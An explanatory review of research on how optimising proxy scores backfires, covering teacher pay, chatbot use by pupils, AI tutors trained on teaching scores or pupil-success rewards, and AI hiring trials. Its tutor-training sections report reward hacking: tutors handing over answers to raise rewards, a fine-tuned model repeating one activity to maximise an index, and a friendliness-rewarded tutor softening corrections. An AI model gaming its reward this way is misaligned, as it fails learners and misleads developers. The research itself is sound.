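Under test-score pay, love of learning fell by about as much as test scores rose, but the fall is less certain. If test-score pay made no difference to love of learning, chance would still produce a gap this large from flat-raise schools about 12 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent by a second method. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5. Andrabi and Brown call the decrease significant in their introduction, which is right only by a lenient standard. The evidence for a gap in love of learning between test-score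 pay and manager-rated pay is somewhat stronger, at 8 per cent by one method and 2.5 by the other. The strongest evidence is for the gap between the two schemes in dislike of school, which chance would produce less than 1 per cent of the time.

### What changed in the classroom

The researchers recorded 6,800 hours of lessons to find out what teachers were doing differently. In a 20-minute observation, test preparation took up about 8 seconds under flat raises and about 42 seconds under test-score pay. This fivefold rise fits the theory, but just over half a minute more seems too short to put many children off learning.

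Other changes in the same lessons were also small, around a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but may have mattered more because they affected the whole lesson. Teachers on test-score pay lectured more and involved pupils less. Their classrooms had a worse mood, with more yelling and more punitive discipline. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes a teacher who moves hours from one task to another. The Pakistani teachers mostly kept the same hours but changed how they treated the class, which a school would not notice by checking its timetable.

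Manager-rated pay produced the same test gains with none of this damage. In the terms of the earlier models, the schools had slack, meaning they could raise scores without giving up anything they valued. Test-score pay led teachers to give something up anyway. When the researchers asked managers to rate imaginary teachers, test progress counted for about twice as much as either classroom discipline or attendance. But other things counted too, so a teacher who raised scores by shouting risked a lower rating.

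Some managers put more weight on test goals than others, and Andrabi and Brown used this variation to check whether the effects grew with the weight. All managers in the trial wrote down criteria, but the criteria affected raises only in the manager-rated schools. A heavier weight on test goals did more harm to socio-emotional development where raises depended on the criteria. Andrabi and Brown estimate that moving a tenth of a teacher's evaluation points to test goals raised test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations and lowered socio-emotional scores by about 0.15. The second figure is very imprecise, but its direction matches the theory's prediction that harm grows with the weight on the target.

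Manager ratings also had drawbacks. Paying teachers according to these ratings did not raise test scores in the fifth of schools where teachers thought their manager judged colleagues least accurately. Andrabi and Brown also summarise a companion paper on gender, in which managers rated male teachers 10 per cent higher than women with similar measured performance when the ratings affected raises, but not when they served only as feedback. A school that switched from test scores to ratings might therefore protect its pupils' love of learning but treat its staff less fairly.

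### How far the Pakistani result reaches

The pupils came from upper-middle-class and upper-class families, and managers observed lessons about twice as often as American principals do. Ratings may work less well where managers rarely see anyone teach. The trial measured the effects of only one year of contracts, so it cannot show whether the dislike of school faded or grew.

The small number of schools is a more serious limit. At the school system's request, the researchers put four schools on manager-rated pay for every one on test-score pay and one on flat raises. The questionnaire covered 126 schools, so the comparison between test-score pay and flat raises probably rests on about 20 schools in each group. The estimated effect of test-score pay on inquisitiveness, the listed quality closest to creativity, is almost exactly zero. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.11 standard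 deviations to a rise of about 0.10, so the study could have missed a loss as large as the gain in test scores.

Two further measures came from the tests themselves. The researchers put questions in random order and looked at how pupils did straight after a hard one. Performance dropped by 5 percentage points under both flat raises and test-score pay, but by 3 under manager-rated pay, which suggests more resilience. Pupils under manager-rated pay also kept up their performance better towards the end of the test. These measures avoid a weakness of self-reports, where a child can tick the answer that adults want. However, seminar audiences suggested them after the data were in, and looking for new outcomes late raises the chance of finding a pattern by luck. The earlier version of the paper, *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (2022), did not include them but reported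 the same main results.

### A practice score that stopped measuring learning

Pupils also have targets, such as marks for practice and homework, and a chatbot can help them reach these without learning anything. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design and gives the raw scores.

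About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a short exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades, so pupils had a reason to aim for a high practice score.

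Only the practice period differed between classes. One group of classes had just their notes and textbook. Another also had a plain chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and similar to ChatGPT. A third had a guided tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions. These included the correct solution, the mistakes pupils commonly make, and a direction to offer hints without giving the answer.

| Classes | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
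|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with books alone, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the guided tutor by 127 per cent. On the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the books-only group, a difference of about 5 marks or 0.2 standard deviations. Pupils who had used the guided tutor scored about the same as the books-only group, but the margin of error runs from about 3 marks lower to 2 marks higher, so the tutor could have had a small effect in either direction.

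If the school had chosen between the three options by practice score, as a company that adjusts its product every few weeks might, it would have ranked the plain chatbot above the textbook, although pupils learned less with the chatbot. It would also have expected huge gains from the guided tutor, although pupils learned about as much with it as with books. Practice scores with the chatbot and the tutor partly reflected the software's help, which pupils did not have in the exam.

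Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the lower exam scores. The chatbot might have taught pupils wrong methods, or pupils might have copied its answers without working through the problems. The first seemed possible because the pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked the chatbot that question, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. If wrong methods were the cause, exam scores should have dropped most on the problems that the chatbot usually got wrong. Its mistakes lowered practice scores a great deal but had little clear effect on exam scores, so copying is the likelier cause.

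This matters for judging newer models, which make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. The same analysis gives estimates for practice problems on which the chatbot never erred. The plain chatbot raised practice scores on those problems by 36 marks and the guided tutor by 34, too small a gap to distinguish the two. The exam estimates still favoured the guided tutor by about 6 marks, but they are too imprecise to establish the size of the difference. More accurate chatbots would therefore tend to raise practice scores while making those scores less useful to the school.

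Pupils also misjudged their own results. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had done worse on the exam or learned less. Those who had used the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they had not. A developer who trained a tutor on pupils' ratings would therefore be using another flawed proxy.

Both kinds of AI help also narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but neither significantly changed the gap in the exam. A school that used practice scores to track equality would therefore have overestimated its progress.

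These findings cover one school, a 2023 model and exams that pupils took within the same 90-minute session. Random assignment makes them strong evidence about those sessions, but weaker evidence about the effects of using a chatbot for months.

### Homework in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over a longer period, 30 months. Nobody assigned these pupils a chatbot. Hardly any of them used AI in September 2022, but about 80 per cent did by June 2025, mostly through Chinese products such as Doubao and DeepSeek. A digital platform recorded marks for weekly homework and the time between opening and submitting each assignment. The local education bureau supplied these records, along with results from monthly closed-book exams.

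The researchers compared pupils who started using AI with pupils who never did. For a girl who began in October 2024, they took the change in her exam scores since September and subtracted the change over the same months among the pupils who never started. If her score fell from 100 to 82 while theirs rose from 100 to 101, the estimated effect would be −19. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, can give the right answer even if the two groups start at different levels, as long as their scores would have moved in parallel without AI. In this county the two groups had almost the same scores and the same trends until the month AI use began.

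After about six months of AI use, pupils' homework scores were 18 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been, and time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to about 45. But monthly exam scores had fallen by 20 per cent. Among pupils who had used AI for two years or more, scores were 24 per cent lower on the entrance exam for senior high school and 18 per cent lower on the one for college. Both exams cover several years of material.

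Better homework marks went with better exam results among pupils who did not use AI, but with worse exam results among AI users whose homework marks were above average. This is the most telling result for a school that relies on homework marks, because a run of excellent homework from an AI user was a warning sign that teachers and parents did not recognise.

About 81 per cent of established users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any pupil without AI, and got high marks. Strömberg and colleagues read this as outsourcing, where pupils let the AI do the work. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, and their scores before AI had been close to average. They may have used AI to check or explain their work. But pupils chose how to use it, and those who spent longer may have had stricter parents or known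 more about how to study, so the comparison does not prove that spending longer on homework would help the others.

### Could something else explain the fall?

A 20 per cent drop equals 1.4 standard deviations in this study, which is enormous for education research. The figure is so high partly because the exam score is an average over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less between pupils than marks in one subject do, so the same percentage drop covers more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, scores fell by 22 per cent, or 0.84 standard deviations, which is still very large.

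In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the Bank's Human Capital Project, questions whether AI caused the decline. An outside event might have pushed some pupils towards AI and also hurt their schoolwork. In parts of China, many parents leave to work elsewhere, and the children they leave behind tend to do worse at school. If a boy turned to a chatbot for help in the same month his parents left, the method would attribute the whole decline in his schoolwork to the chatbot.

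Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large falls in scores almost never happen without AI. Only five pupils who were not using it saw their average exam score fall by more than 20 per cent over six months. Most pupils had not yet started using AI in 2022 and 2023, so if family crises often caused falls of this size, many of those pupils should have had one. Demombynes accepts that outside events cannot explain the entire result, expects their role to be very minor, and calls the study careful and rigorous. The reply convincingly rebuts the idea that AI had no effect, but the true effect could still be somewhat below 20 per cent.

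The dates when pupils started using AI are another weak point. Pupils reported them in a survey in June 2025, in some cases more than two years after starting. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered with each AI tool, but nobody checked that they did. If pupils had generally given dates that were too late, their exam scores would have begun falling before the reported start, but the scores did not. Dates that were too early would make the decline look more gradual than it was without changing its final size.

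A problem that is harder to dismiss is that the 20 per cent loss in exam scores seems too large to be explained by the time saved on homework. Pupils saved between 2.2 and 2.8 hours a week, only 5 or 6 per cent of their study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils also outsourced shorter weekday tasks, and that practising a topic at home helps them follow the next lesson. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure either.

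The entrance exams give weaker evidence than the monthly ones because each pupil sits them only once or twice, so earlier trends cannot be checked. Still, the pattern is consistent with AI use reducing learning, since losses built up slowly in exams that cover several years and quickly in exams on recent work. Pupils who used AI more also lost more in monthly exams, from about 5 per cent for those who reported up to one hour a week to about 30 per cent for those who reported five hours or more. This suggests that AI use caused the losses but does not prove it, because heavy users may differ from light users in other ways.

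The penalty five months after starting fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent in June 2025. The same decline appeared within one fixed group of early users, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

The Turkish trial and the Chinese study make up for some of each other's weaknesses, and together they make a strong case that marks for work done with a chatbot can rise while learning falls. The Turkish trial used random assignment, which rules out migrating parents as an explanation, and the effect appeared within one session. The Chinese study found the same split between assisted and unassisted scores over years of ordinary use.

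### Where pupils learned more

AI help does not always have this result. Kestin, Miller and colleagues ran a trial of an AI tutor in a Harvard physics course (*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*). Students took two lessons in random order, one in class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students work on problems during the lesson instead of mainly listening. According to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), the AI tutor roughly doubled the learning gain on a test straight afterwards.

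The Turkish exam also came right after the lesson, so timing does not explain why the results differ, but the students and the task may. Kestin's tutor taught new material to undergraduates at a highly selective university, whereas the teenagers using the Turkish chatbot were revising for marks and could ask it for the answers. Strömberg and colleagues write that the Harvard trial shows what a well-designed tool can do for highly motivated students. The trial covered two lessons, so it provides little evidence about the effects over a year of lessons.

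Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. It took place in daily sessions for pupils who were behind in mathematics. In each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other grades continued with their usual help from teachers and other software.

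The researchers measured the program's effect with a benchmark test the district already used, so help from the tutor could not inflate the result. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Pupils who took part actively for a full year gained an estimated 0.14. These gains are modest but useful, especially at about $15 per pupil per year.

The AI may have had little to do with the gains. Other research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor points to similar gains per hour of practice. In the second year, 96 per cent of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

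In the Chinese results, teenagers readily used chatbots that did their homework, while the Tennessee pupils mostly ignored one that made them think. This suggests that a company trying to increase use of its tutor has a reason to make it give answers more freely. Khan Academy instead redesigned its site in 2026 so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice.

A practice rule can fail to improve learning even when no chatbot supplies the answers. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a mastery rule in mathematics practice that had pupils aim for three correct answers in a row. More pupils reached three in a row under the rule, but the rule alone did not improve what they remembered on a later test. Pupils did best on that test when the mastery exercise included an AI tutor, but even these results were only marginally significant and mostly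 limited to the material in the first exercise. The fractions program described earlier, which moves a pupil on after three correct answers, could likewise report more mastery without the class remembering any more.

### Creativity and emotional development went largely unmeasured

In the Turkish and Chinese studies, learning itself suffered. The main studies collected little evidence on creativity, emotional development or pupils' ability to work together, so the effects on these remain unclear.

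| Study | Measure of learning | What else the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Andrabi and Brown | Tests by the research team | Love of learning, ethics, citizenship, inquisitiveness, dislike of school, classroom behaviour |
| Bastani and colleagues | Closed-book exam, same session | Pupils' opinions of the sessions and of their own learning |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Monthly and entrance exams | Homework scores and time |
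| Kestin and colleagues | Test after each lesson | Students' perceptions of the lessons |
| Oreopoulos and Low | District benchmark test | Practice time and messages to the tutor |

None of the five studies tested creativity or collaboration among pupils, and only the Pakistani trial, which involved no AI, measured several sides of socio-emotional development. The best evidence that a test-score target can damage love of learning therefore comes from human teachers, since the best studies of AI help did not measure it. The hypothesis that an AI tutor trained to raise test scores would make children like school less is reasonable, but it depends on combining these two bodies of evidence. The Pakistani teachers also seem to have done some of the harm by shouting and punishing, and there is no obvious reason a tutoring program would do either.

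The missing data should not be read as good news either. The Tennessee trial found higher mathematics scores and no sign of harm, but it included no measure that could have detected a loss of curiosity. The Chinese pupils who outsourced their homework gained more than two free hours a week, which they may have spent with friends, asleep or on their phones. Their emotional development could have improved or suffered depending on how they used that time, and exam results cannot determine which happened.

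There is somewhat more evidence on fairness, because researchers can compare exam scores between groups of pupils. In the Chinese county, pupils who had been in the top third before AI lost 24 per cent in monthly exams, and those in the bottom third lost 16 per cent. The gap between strong and weak pupils narrowed, but only because the strong ones fell further. A county that measured fairness by this gap would have recorded an improvement even though AI left both groups worse off. Boys lost slightly more than girls, 22 per cent against 18, mainly because they reported using AI for longer.

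In a review of learning outcomes, Microsoft (2025), which sells AI products to schools, describes some studies in which AI helped students with disabilities and others in which it widened existing inequalities. The review also treats human connection and self-efficacy (students' belief in their own ability) as conditions for learning that AI can change. It notes that students can overestimate what they have mastered, as the Turkish pupils did.

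Some newer work looks beyond scores. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a June 2026 draft reported on by FutureEd, an education policy centre, studied teachers who used AI for their own work. Alp Sungu, the lead author, said that teachers who delegate their work to AI teach less well. The damage was greatest among pupils whose teachers had been weaker to begin with, and those pupils also scored lower in their final exams. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) registered a large British trial that will compare AI tutors with human experts. Its main outcome is a standardised mathematics test, but pupils will also report their self-efficacy, motivation and attitudes to learning from mistakes. Turkish pupils misjudged how much they had learned from a chatbot, so these reports will need checking against what pupils do, perhaps by seeing whether they persist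 with a hard problem without a tutor.

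## An experiment that trained an AI tutor on a teaching score

A developer who distrusts practice marks and pupils' ratings could score the teaching itself, then train a tutor to raise that score. Barlog, Craig and Peng (2026) do a version of this in *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors*. They combine six sub-scores into an index of how well a reply suits the learner, and use the index as feedback to improve the tutor's replies.

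Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested whether raising a teaching score improves teaching. They built a score from well-known theories of learning, then fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on chosen examples) to raise that score. Educators rated the model's lesson plans from before and after fine-tuning, without knowing that anything had changed. The score rose sharply, but the ratings fell.

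### The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index

The index is supposed to measure how well a tutor adapts its teaching to the learner. The tutor first reads an 80- to 120-word description of an invented learner, which covers what she knows, what she wants to learn and how she studies. It then plans five activities for her. For each activity, it makes five decisions, each with four options, and briefly describes each choice in writing.

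| Decision | Range of the four options |
|---|---|
| Content complexity | From basic exposition to advanced critical work |
| Cognitive task | From forming a first idea of the topic, through practice, to connecting ideas |
| Support | From direct guidance to leaving the learner in charge |
| Engagement | From receiving information to working with others |
| Approach to the subject | Following procedures, investigating, interpreting or designing |

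A plan therefore contains 25 choices. Fixed tables give each choice a score from −1 to +1 that depends on the learner's situation, such as whether she is a beginner, whether she studies alone, and whether her goal is to remember facts or analyse them. The index is the average of the 25 scores, and the written descriptions do not affect it.

For a beginner who wants to understand basic facts, for example, basic exposition scores 1.0 in the tables, structured explanation 0.5, analytical treatment −0.5 and advanced critical work −1.0. Few teachers would disagree with that ranking for a single activity.

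### Why repeating one activity gives the best score

The trouble starts when the index averages five activities. These are three ways of choosing the content for the same beginner:

| Content of the five activities | Average score |
|---|---|
| Exposition twice, explanation twice, then analysis | 0.5 |
| Exposition three times, then explanation twice | 0.8 |
| Exposition five times | 1.0 |

The first plan is closest to what a teacher might do, since it starts with the basics and moves on as the beginner learns. It earns half the possible score. Each time the tutor replaces an explanation with another basic exposition, the average rises by 0.1.

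The tables score each activity separately, so the choice made for one activity doesn't affect the best choice for the next. They also treat the learner as a beginner throughout, so the best choice for the first activity is still the best for the fifth. Because the plan's score is an average, it is highest when every activity uses the best option. The same reasoning applies to the other four decisions. The highest-scoring plan is therefore one activity repeated five times, and more accurate tables would only change which activity that is.

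### The experiment

The researchers first scored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,000 invented learners. Its plans averaged +0.29, compared with about +0.18 for options chosen at random. The researchers selected the 30 lowest-scoring plans for correction and used the 8 highest-scoring plans as controls. The 30 plans averaged +0.05 and were mostly for beginners practising a new skill.

Outsiders cannot directly fine-tune Gemini's internal settings, so the researchers used an open model, Qwen3-32B. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored about the same as Gemini on the 30 weak cases and repeated itself about as often. The researchers then trained it on 589 examples, each pairing a learner with a plan that had the highest possible score. These examples included the 30 weak cases.

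Thirty-one educators completed two rounds of rating, several weeks apart. All had a degree in education and were taking a graduate programme on AI and education. In each round, every educator rated eight plans from 1 to 5 for how well each plan suited the learner. In the second round, the fine-tuned model's plans replaced the 30 weak plans, and the 8 controls stayed the same.

| Plans | Index before | Index after | Rating before | Rating after |
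|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 corrected | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 controls | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

Ratings of the corrected plans fell on all six questions the educators answered. Ratings of the controls held steady, so the drop was not due to the raters becoming stricter.

The fine-tuned model repeated the same choices across all five activities in every case, including for 200 learners who were not in its training examples. Two human coders read a sample of educators' comments on each plan's weakest aspect. They found complaints about repetition in 19 to 25 per cent of the comments on corrected plans and in at most 3 per cent of the comments on the original plans. The index left out variety, which fell to its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts for an omitted goal.

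The model also stopped distinguishing between learners on one of the five decisions, the choice of cognitive task. It gave all 200 new learners repeated practice, although the untuned model had used all four options. The score for that decision dropped from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall index still rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because scores for the other four decisions increased. A developer who watched only this average would have concluded that the tutor was adapting better.

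The test material contributed to that failure. The right cognitive task depends partly on how far the learner has progressed, and the descriptions contained little information about this. When the researchers asked Qwen to infer the learner's stage from the description, it was right 32.5 per cent of the time, barely more than the 32 per cent it would have scored by always guessing the most common stage.

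### How much the ratings prove

The researchers worked out which plans scored highest and trained the model to imitate them. Every one of those plans was repetitive, even where the scoring tables rated two options equally. For a learner who knows the basics and has to apply them, structured explanation and analytical treatment both score 0.75, so alternating them would not have lowered the score, but the training examples still repeated one. The 100 per cent repetition rate therefore mainly shows that the model learned its examples well. The arithmetic is stronger evidence that the index rewards repetition, and it holds for any method of training.

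The wording of the descriptions may also have lowered the ratings. The training examples described the choices using a bank of 100 stock phrases, and the fine-tuned model copied these word for word in 748 of its 750 descriptions. The new descriptions were shorter and hardly mentioned the learner. In the coders' sample, educators who complained of repetition gave corrected plans an average of 2.2, but those who did not still gave only 3.2, far below the original 4.46. Some of them may have disliked the repetition without saying so, but the stock phrases probably account for part of the fall. Pairing the repeated choices with the model's own descriptions would separate the effect of the choices from that of the stock phrases.

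No educator rated plans from the untuned Qwen model, so some of the drop could also reflect the switch from Gemini to Qwen. The researchers reply that the two models had nearly equal index scores and repeated themselves equally often. This is only partly reassuring, because educators' ratings of the original plans had no clear relation to the index. The 30 plans with the lowest index scores and the 8 with the highest received almost the same ratings.

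That last finding also complicates the paper's main conclusion, that optimising a valid measure can still be harmful. If educators could not tell high-scoring plans from low-scoring ones, the index may never have been a valid measure of good teaching. This remains uncertain because 90 per cent of the first-round ratings were 4 or 5, which left little room for differences to appear. No one used the plans to teach a pupil either, so the study measured educators' opinions of the teaching, not its effect on learning.

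### Attempts to keep the variety

The researchers trained four more versions of the model, each on examples that corrected only one decision and left the others as varied as before. The index started at about 0.19. The best of these versions raised it to 0.25, while correcting every decision raised it to 0.40. Correcting one decision therefore produced at most about a third of the full gain, and the researchers conclude that a high score is practically impossible without repetition.

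That conclusion goes too far, because each of these versions corrected only one of five decisions and so could not have matched a model with all five corrected. In the example above, a plan with two kinds of content still scored 0.8 out of 1.0. A developer might keep much of the gain by accepting a good score instead of pushing for the best one, but nobody has trained a model that way on this index.

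The researchers also scored the plans as if the learner made progress, counting a beginner as having basic knowledge from the third activity onwards. For the learner in the example, exposition is then worth only 0.5 and explanation 0.75, so the best plan becomes two expositions followed by three explanations. Repetition was the best plan in only 45 of the 432 possible combinations of circumstances.

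But the revised index still did not match the educators' strong preference for the original plans. The corrected plans' lead over the originals shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. With faster or slower progress, the lead ranged from −0.02 to 0.15 and never clearly reversed. The researchers only rescored existing plans, so it remains unknown whether a model trained on the revised index would teach better.

Their most useful recommendation for anyone who designs a teaching score, and the easiest to follow, is to publish an example of what would get a perfect score. Here that example would have been the same activity five times in a row, and anyone who looked at it would have seen the problem before training began. They also recommend scoring a sequence as a whole, and testing adaptation with pairs of learners who differ in only one respect, to see whether the tutor treats them differently. They suggest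 showing raters some deliberately poor plans too, so that the raters use more of the scale.

### Rewarding a tutor for its pupil's progress

Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that earned higher rewards. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small tutor model this way by having it discuss mathematics problems with another language model that simulated a pupil. The reward was the pupil's success rate on the problem afterwards, minus a penalty if AI judges decided that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

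Suppose giving the answer leads to 90 per cent success and hinting leads to 60 per cent. Without a penalty, the tutor scores 0.9 for giving the answer and 0.6 for hinting. A penalty of 0.75 for giving the answer reduces that score to 0.15, so hinting scores higher. The trained tutors behaved much as this calculation predicts.

| Tutor | Rise in the pupil's success rate | Conversations in which it gave away the solution |
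|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Training on success alone made the tutor far more likely to hand over answers. When training included the penalty, the tutor achieved more success than it had originally and handed over fewer answers. Both could improve because the original tutor had room to get better at each, but once a tutor is well trained, improving one makes the other worse.

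The simulated pupil took its test on the same problem and could still see the tutor's words, so the tutor could score unusually well by giving the answer. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), the simulated pupil instead has to solve a new, similar problem and can see only its own side of the conversation. The tutor also loses its reward for the whole conversation if it says something false or gives away the solution.

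Without these two conditions, a small version of the tutor gave away the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, compared with 31 per cent with them. The pupil's measured gain was almost identical, at 0.23 and 0.25. This simulated pupil did as well with answers as with hints, so even a good test of learning did not stop the tutor from giving them away. But the Turkish teenagers who could ask a chatbot for answers did worse in their exam, so a simulated pupil can be misleading about the effect of giving answers.

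The largest version of the tutor also changed in ways that nobody had asked for. Requests for the pupil to justify an answer rose from 9 to 22 per cent of its teaching moves, probably because they got the pupil to write down reasoning it could use again. The tutor stopped setting independent work, which has benefits over several problems, while the reward covered only one. The reward gave no credit for encouragement, which stayed rare but did not decline, going from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent.

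*ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a paper on a tutor for medical students, reports that in early experiments, rewarding friendliness made the tutor soften or avoid corrections, even when a student proposed something dangerous. Rewarding it for reaching the right diagnosis made it reveal the diagnosis too early. The final reward combines separate scores so that a pleasant style cannot make up for a safety failure.

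### Whether outside raters agreed

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained an AI tutor with a score that rewarded eight qualities at once, including accuracy, adaptation to the pupil and emotional support. In blind comparisons of conversations, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original model 66 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The AI judge scored whole conversations and took account of what the simulated pupil had learned so far, so repeating one good move would not guarantee a high score. This is likely one reason why a higher score went with teaching that the teachers preferred. They still preferred two leading general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, to the trained tutor.

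A chess experiment in *StudentSim* (2026) suggests that the choice of simulated pupil matters too. Training rewarded the tutor for how much its advice improved the pupil's move. Competitive chess players rated the advice without knowing which version of the tutor had given it. After training with the language model GPT-5.4 as the pupil, the share of advice they found free of misleading errors fell from 75.7 to 71.6 per cent. With 74 ratings, that gap amounts to three pieces of advice and could be due to chance. Their rating for personalisation also fell, from 2.80 to 2.42 out of 5.

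A simulated pupil built from real players' games gave much better results, with 90.5 per cent of the advice free of misleading errors and a personalisation rating of 3.93. But the reward used with this pupil also included checks on teaching style and on whether the tutor described the board correctly, so the more realistic pupil may explain only part of the improvement.

In *LearnLM* (2024), a Google team trained a model on human raters' judgements of how well replies followed a particular teacher's or developer's instructions, such as "do not reveal the answer". This let the team avoid a fixed definition of good teaching. Education experts preferred the trained model to the one it was based on, but only moderately.

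*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI tutors, found much less evidence from real pupils than from raters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial with 165 pupils. Those taught by LearnLM got 66 per cent of first questions on the next topic right, compared with 61 per cent for those taught by human tutors. The true difference could be anywhere from slightly in the human tutors' favour to 12 points in LearnLM's.

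Human tutors checked every LearnLM message before it went out. They approved about three quarters with little or no change. Their edits most often adjusted the pace, for example when LearnLM kept questioning a pupil who was losing patience, and another fifth of the edits changed the tone. People therefore supplied some of the patience and warmth in the trial. No pupil used the original model, so the trial cannot show how much the special training helped. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain in mathematics in Sierra Leone, but it compares lessons that used the AI with ordinary lessons, so it cannot show this either.

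The clearest confirmation with real pupils comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a program that chooses exercises. The program estimates a pupil's mastery from solution attempts and chatbot conversations, simulates how different series of exercises would change that mastery, and picks the next exercise from the best series. Unlike the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index, it updates its estimate after every exercise, so the best difficulty can change. The test took place in a five-month programming course with 770 pupils at ten high schools in Taipei. All had the same chatbot, but a random half received exercises chosen by the program and the rest followed a fixed order. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in a final exam taken without AI.

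## Trials and matched-résumé tests of AI in hiring

In three recent trials, researchers randomly assigned real job applications to a hiring process with AI or to one without it. Each trial measured an outcome employers want to improve and also gathered some evidence on fairness, so the trials can show whether improving one has to worsen the other.

### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) studied a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about 60 per cent of the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent, 20 per cent to one with a human recruiter, and 20 per cent to a choice between the two. Zhao and Wei point out that the headline results compare only the 53,660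 applications assigned directly to the AI or to a recruiter.

The voice agent began each call by telling applicants that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as work experience and willingness to work shifts, and it could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer a job.

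The 2026 version reports that AI interviews made an offer 12 per cent more likely, more people started work and stayed, and hired workers' productivity did not decline. An earlier version with the same title, by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), gives the detailed figures.

| Outcome per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 | +12% |
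| Started the job | 56 | 66 | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 | +17% |

The gain was about eight more people lasting a month in the job for every 1,000 who applied. It came from more people starting work, since about 82 per cent of those who started were still there a month later whichever interviewer they had. This is some evidence that recruiters had not just lowered their standards, because weaker hires would probably have left or lost their jobs sooner. But a month is a short test in an industry where, by American estimates, up to 60 per cent of workers leave each year.

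The AI's interviews were more thorough, with half covering ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters gave slightly higher marks to applicants the AI had interviewed, 2.01 out of 3 against 1.90. They knew who had conducted each interview, so they may have judged their own interviewees more harshly. But about 5 per cent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 per cent because the system broke down.

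Time to hire did not improve. Among people hired through remote interviews, the AI reached the typical applicant a few hours sooner, but the wait between interview and decision rose from 2.6 days to 6.7 because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. The time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A firm that judged the AI by time to hire might have dropped it, even though it brought in more workers who stayed. Any savings would depend on the vendor. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that in a low-wage country, a human interview costs about $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03.

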